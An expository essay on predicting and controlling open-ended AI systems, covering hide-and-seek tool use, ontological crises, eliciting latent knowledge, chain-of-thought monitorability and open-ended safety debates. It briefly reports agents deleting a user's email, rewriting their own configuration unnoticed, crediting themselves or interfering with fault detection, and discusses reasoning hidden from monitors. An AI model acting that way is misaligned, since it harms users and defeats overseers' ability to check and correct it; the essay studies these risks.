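In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, a well-documented case, the designers failed to foresee what a system would find in a space they had built themselves. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game. Hiders gained a point at each time step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite score, and using boxes or ramps did not itself earn or lose points for either team.

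Both teams learned by playing against each other, and each successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve.

| Strategy | Games played by then | Did the designers expect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run | Early in training | Yes |
| Hiders build forts from boxes | About 25 million | Yes |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | About 100 million | Yes |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million | Yes, as the last stage |
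| Seekers "surf" on boxes to the forts | About 380 million | No |
| Hiders lock the boxes first | About 458 million | No |

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* is the source for the last strategy's count and for the statement that the first four strategies did not surprise the designers. Baker and colleagues report 132.3 million games to reach the fourth stage in a separate comparison of training settings, so the counts are only rough.

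To surf, a seeker moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' fort. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker that grabbed the box beneath it and pushed itself forward took the box along. The designers had written that rule but seem not to have foreseen that agents could use it to ride boxes. OpenAI later wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

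The length of the search doesn't fully explain the surprise. The designers had foreseen strategies that took 100 million games to appear. They didn't need to run the games to think of using a ramp to get over a wall, because they already had a category for that use. EURISKO's lifeboat was similar, since the rules of the game already allowed its new role.

After seeing all six strategies, Baker and colleagues wrote that the space of strategies was "inherently bounded" and that a seventh was unlikely. They may well be right, but they had also expected no more after the fourth.

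Nobody could have identified all of these strategies from the scores alone. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues tracked the strategies partly by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. This method works only if researchers already suspect that boxes and ramps are important.

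### Predicting the end without the means

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI and mathematics website Arbital, applies the problem to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play equally well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", because a person with a copy of the program could run it. The principle therefore applies to forecasters who can't do enough computation in their heads.

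*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the difficulty of predicting such a system as a formal impossibility result. But as a program gets stronger, people can become more confident of the result even though they are less sure of its moves. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

Arbital illustrates the difference with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities a spectator gives to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but very different expectations about who will win. A move that the spectator thought unlikely probably has an advantage the spectator missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

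Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives an everyday example of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. When a friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city, the visitor can be confident of arriving without being able to predict any of the turns. One commenter made the idea less mysterious by pointing out that thermostats are predictable in the same way, since the room will stay near 20°C even though nobody can say when the heating will come on.

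The visitor's confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to reach the airport, drives well and knows the city. A forecaster of a learning system often knows only the system's goal, and sometimes not even that. Someone watching hide-and-seek could safely have predicted that each team would get better at countering the other. Ray's Tierra had no goal, so a forecaster could predict much less about it this way. Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective, so this kind of forecast is weakest for some of the systems people would most like to use it on.

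Yudkowsky adds that the size of the setting affects how predictable a system is. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't surprise a person who also plays perfectly. A strong chess program can surprise a beginner with its moves, but the beginner can still be sure that it won't act outside the game, for example by knocking the board over.

### Budgets, totals and particular abilities

Forecasters can use a system's resource limits to make predictions that don't depend on its goal. In Zhu and Van Roy's row of switches, an agent that only ever considers the first 50 can't gain more than 50 bits of useful information, however well it learns. In hide-and-seek, agents that learned from batches of 64,000 short stretches of play reached the fourth strategy in 34 hours, while those with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it. Such limits show what a system can't reach, but not which of the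 things within reach it will find.

Totals are often easier to predict than their parts, as with the gas in the room. Suppose a developer has 1,000 test problems, and each has a 30% chance of becoming solvable with the next model. If the problems are independent, the model will very probably solve between 270 and 330 of them, though nobody can say which ones. If they all depend on the same missing skill, the model will solve either all 1,000 or none. The forecast is therefore only as good as the assumption that the problems don't all depend on the same skill. Sudden jumps do happen, as with the network that learned modular addition.

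The 2025 dispute over reinforcement learning suggests a way to predict particular abilities. If training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally, developers can sample the model hundreds of times before this training, and the problems it solves at least once are the ones it is likely to solve regularly afterward. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that this method would have worked fairly well for the mathematics and programming problems they tested. It would have failed for some puzzles in *ProRL* that only the trained model ever solved.

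Measuring the success rate of each step and multiplying the rates would catch some of those cases, but small errors compound quickly. If a solution takes 30 independent steps, a success rate of 95% per step gives 21% for the whole solution, 97% gives 40%, and 99% gives 74%, so an error of two percentage points per step can put the forecast off by a factor of nearly two.

The 2026 proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis didn't need the new concepts that mathematicians had expected, so they had wrongly predicted the method even though everyone knew exactly what would count as success.

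## Controlling a system whose concepts change

Most methods of controlling a learning system assume that the words people use to write its goals, tests and prohibitions will keep their meaning. That assumption is safe when a system searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and nobody changes Lean's definitions during the search. But if the system's own vocabulary changes, the words may no longer mean what people intended.

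Suppose the gardener's rule is "water whenever the soil is dry", where "dry" means that sensor A reads "yes". The controller then gets probes at several depths and learns a better model of the bed, which represents dryness at the surface and at the roots separately. When only the surface is dry, the rule doesn't settle whether to water, and the gardener never decided because the question had not come up. Another model might predict plant growth without using soil moisture, and then nothing in it would correspond to "dry". *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that human concepts also split, merge and change their names as explanations improve. But people can ask one another what they meant.

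### A goal for a longer corridor

De Blanc (2011) named the problem and first treated it mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's *ontology* is the model it uses to describe its surroundings, and its *utility function* gives each state in that model a number for how desirable it is. An agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer work out which states are good.

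De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones. The translation, φ, turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states, and the agent values the new state at the average utility of the old ones. To find φ, a program also looks for a translation ψ in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other:

1. The program translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there and translates the result back. This should match what the new model predicts for the same action.
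2. The translated state should also predict the same sensor signals.
3. Both tests should work in reverse, starting from the old model.

The program adds up the mismatches and looks for the φ and ψ that give the smallest total. It measures each mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the translation the program found, with rounded figures. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

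| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over well, since the right end is still the right end. The other goal doesn't, because the square that was both third from the left and next to the right end in the short corridor corresponds to two different squares in the long one. The translation ranks the square next to the end higher and gives the middle square half the value, but nothing in the untranslated goal supports either choice.

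Translating the middle square there and back returns the same square only about 28% of the time and otherwise nearly always returns one of its neighbours, so De Blanc's statement that the round trip nearly recovers a state is generous for that square. The program settled on different answers from different starting points, and these figures come from the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it doesn't cover a controller that gains a frost sensor.

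An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its inputs, such as a reward signal, because those don't change when its model does. But then it may have a reason to manipulate the signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model. The designer would describe what to look for, and the agent would match the description to structures in the model. This removes some of the incentive to manipulate the inputs, but the agent still has to find the right match, as in the corridor.

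### When a translation must exist

Some concepts are safer to build goals on than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concept is certain to have a translation into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two separate parts of a gas at equilibrium but explain them with different hidden quantities. Alice uses temperature. She can be sure that Bob's quantities determine it if temperature meets two conditions:

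- **Mediation:** once she knows the temperature, the details of one part tell her nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Bob's quantities must also satisfy mediation, so they must account for everything the two parts have in common, including the temperature. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use the complete state of either part as his hidden quantity. Alice's concept is therefore guaranteed to have a translation only if she could determine it from each part alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

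Frost might pass this test, since either of two neighbouring flower beds would reveal it. "A good time to water" probably wouldn't, because it depends partly on what the gardener wants. The guarantee also requires both agents to make the same predictions about the things they observe, but people most need a translation when a system predicts better than they do. Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't provide a way to find the translation.

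*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is really happening, but they can train it only on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the AI's model of the situation into human terms. Another, the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers in every training case and differ only where the person would be mistaken.

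Preferring simple reporters doesn't reliably select the right one. Suppose a human simulator takes a million symbols to write out and a direct translator takes 100,000. A penalty on length then favours the translator. But if the AI's model grows until the translator needs two million symbols, the same penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time, though they found cases where that could fail too. These worst-case arguments don't establish how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

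*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which a translation swaps the meanings of "one" and "zero" and still gives consistent results. Consistency alone therefore can't determine what a machine's concept means. Somebody has to determine the meaning another way, for example by matching a few concepts whose meaning is already known.

### New words for machine concepts

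These approaches look for human concepts inside a machine, but some machine concepts may have no human counterpart. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for the machine concepts that lack one. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might suffice, but say it would be awkward to use and harder to combine with other ideas than a single word, as "house" is combined in "houseboat". They also reject the idea that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow, because superhuman systems will probably understand things that people don't. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence of convergence so far, including the many human concepts that researchers have found in neural networks. Both could be right, since a system can share most human concepts and still have others.

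In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma, a small language model, new words for properties of answers, such as flattery or brevity. For each new word, they trained only the numbers that represent it, using example answers with that property, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then used the word to ask for that kind of answer. Across seven properties, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

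The model could also describe what a new word meant. Hewitt and colleagues tested a description by substituting it for the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but in that average, overshoots on some properties offset shortfalls on others. Counting every overshoot as 100% reduces the average to about 78%. The description of a word for using "like" very often closed only 32% of the gap.

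In one experiment, Gemma produced "lack" when asked for synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened answers from another model, Gemini. So a description can pass the test and still tell a person very little. The seven properties were also already human concepts, so the experiment is better evidence that people can steer a model with new words than that they can understand concepts a model has formed itself.

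The chess study with AlphaZero did start from the machine's concepts, but taught them through examples instead of new words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first version of that study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that after training, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. Even experts who see a machine's idea may not trust it enough to use it.

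### Reasoning outside human language

People can check a system more easily if it does part of its work in words. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a monitoring program can look through it for signs of trouble. A model could instead pass *vectors*, long lists of numbers, from one step to the next, or use symbols it learned for itself. Overseers would then have no text they can read to catch a bad plan before the model acts on it, or to find out afterwards what went wrong.

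*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much reasoning a model could do without showing it, using the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through readable output. Output counts as readable only if the model first learned its symbols from human material, has not gained new ones that lack a human meaning, and has not come to use the original ones as a code for some other kind of data.

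When a model with 100 layers of calculation writes 1,000 words in an ordinary design, no chain of unseen calculation is much longer than 100 layers, because each chain ends in a word. If the model passes vectors back to itself for 1,000 steps instead, a chain can run through 100,000 layers. Sheffield and colleagues found that the length of the longest chain has grown slowly in models with public weights and would probably keep growing slowly in ordinary designs, but that some proposed designs could increase it enormously. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can calculate it before they train a model. However, it measures the room for unseen reasoning, not how readable the text is, so ordinary training could make the text unintelligible without changing the measure, as Sheffield and colleagues accept.

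*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) studied an intermediate design that runs the same layers several times for each word. It tested whether models that were given hints mentioned using them in their written reasoning. In one stress test on logic problems, going from four loops to eight lowered a small model's monitorability score from about 78% to 42%. The scores also fell on two other kinds of task but changed little on the remaining five. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. More internal computation can therefore make reasoning harder to monitor, but it doesn't always, and the largest model tested with different numbers of loops had only 2.6 billion parameters.

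Written reasoning can also mislead. *Alignment Games* (2026), a proposal for repairing mismatched concepts between people and AI, notes that a system's explanations do not necessarily reveal how it processes information.

### Control against creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-ended search is hard to control because its designers influence the results only indirectly. It distinguishes the designer's real aim, the incentives that drive the search, and the incentives of the agents the search produces. For example, if a designer had used biological evolution with the aim of creating beneficial intelligence, the search would still have rewarded only survival and reproduction, and the resulting humans would have had their own desires, such as hunger and love.

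Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what is good about human life comes from people's ability to pursue things other than reproduction. An open-ended system might similarly need the freedom to go beyond the incentives that shaped it. But the human example also supports the opposite conclusion, because a designer who wanted people to reproduce as much as possible would see birth control as a loss of control, even though it is good for people.

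Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, while the cane toads that people released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, but one of their more useful suggestions is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random choices. The more the copies diverge, the less a designer can expect to predict from the starting conditions.

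Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) take a firmer view in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which first appeared in 2025. They list seven kinds of risk: unpredictability, weak control, misalignment, poor traceability, wasted resources, social harm, and trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety. Their central argument is that a safety certificate can go out of date while the system runs, because a test may correctly find that the system's present results carry an acceptable risk, but a later result can exceed the limit.

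Sheth and colleagues support this with reports about OpenClaw, a popular software agent. In one, an agent whose memory had filled up lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's email. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. Both are online reports of single incidents. The first looks more like a memory fault than a result of open-endedness, but the second is close to what the paper warns about.

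The paper also claims that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. This seems too strong. It may be true of a system that is already as good as it can be on all three, but fixing a faulty test could make most real systems safer without making them slower or less inventive.

### The case for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI, and Cao and Yang argue that the deepest advances come from new concepts. Concepts such as number, energy and gene changed which problems people could state. They think such ideas survive in science partly because many researchers follow their own curiosity, and that AI may need a similar variety of explorers. If they are right, strict control would block the most important discoveries. The proofs of 2026 weaken this argument for mathematics, but not for fields that depend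 on new kinds of measurement.

Open-ended search can also improve safety by producing a wide variety of difficult inputs, which developers can use to find a model's faults before releasing it. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that the same inventiveness can produce failures that are harder to predict. That is a good reason to be cautious about deploying an open-ended system, but a weaker reason to be cautious about using one in a laboratory to test a fixed model. They also discuss the hope that groups of agents will come to cooperate on their own, but respond that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last elsewhere.

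Another objection is that restrictions will either fail or stifle the system. Sheth and colleagues respond that they don't want to constrain development broadly, only to analyse the risks in advance. This is milder than the paper's stated position that people must address the risks before further development.

### What the available measures stop, and what they cost

Denying the garden controller a frost sensor keeps its possible rules few enough to check by hand, but the right rule isn't among them. Restricting a system's primitives and inputs this way prevents it from acting on distinctions it can't draw, but it can still find new uses for what it has, as the hide-and-seek agents did with boxes. A physical device may also have inputs the designer didn't list, as the evolved radio did. Sheth and colleagues suggest a softer restriction, which limits how complex or novel each new result may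 be. This would give people time to keep up but could also block a large, useful advance, and they report no test of it.

Limits on actions and resources can still work after a system's concepts change if people can enforce them without relying on the system's vocabulary. A valve that passes at most 20 litres a day prevents a flood whatever model the controller uses, although the controller could still waste all 20 litres on a frosty night. How much a resource limit hinders discovery depends on how much searching the useful results require. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a new rule for packing items into containers, so a cap of 100,000 would have prevented the discovery. Limiting actions also limits what a system can learn by experiment. If the controller may not open the tap at night, it can't briefly test for a frozen pipe then.

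Ecoffet and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal, *selective discovery*, in which a search finds good candidates without ever trying a harmful one. A simple version is to find as many new ways through a maze as possible without hitting a wall. This is difficult because the search must identify harmful candidates before trying them, while looking for candidates unlike any it has tried. They proposed it as a benchmark and reported no results.

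The best evidence for keeping the verifier out of a system's reach comes from failures, such as the EURISKO heuristic that credited itself and the Darwin Gödel Machine agents that interfered with fault detection. Protecting the verifier prevents a system from changing its own score but not from exploiting a badly designed test. Ofria's test in Avida, for example, failed even though the programs couldn't edit it. A fixed test may also limit discovery by rejecting a concept whose value appears only later (Cao and Yang's verifier gap). But people can revise a protected verifier between runs, provided they understand the new concepts well enough to judge them.

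A faulty primitive affects everything the system later builds with it, so it makes sense to check new primitives before reusing them. If 200 later programs would call a faulty function, one early check could avoid 200 repairs. For a concept with a verbal description, the check could include Hewitt and colleagues' test of whether the description produces the same behaviour as the concept. However, each check delays useful primitives as well as harmful ones. Checking primitives one at a time also misses problems that arise only when they are combined, and a library of 100 functions already has 4,950 pairs.

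Existing systems give little direct evidence about such checks. DreamCoder tests whether a new function shortens programs, not whether it is safe. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw's public collection of reusable skills grew to more than 5,400 while the agent was still new, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This suggests that reuse can easily outpace checking, but doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities an earlier check would have caught.

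In a staged release, developers give a system more users, powers or contact with the world only after it has behaved well with fewer. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest, but did not try, training POET's walkers in one simulation and testing them in another with different physics before anyone builds a robot. Staging should catch common failures, but one that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000. Staging also delays whatever the system could learn only from the real world. If the system keeps adding concepts, the version that enters the next stage may differ from the one that passed the last. Developers could freeze its set of concepts during each trial, which would make the results more reliable but stop it from building new ones until the trial was over.
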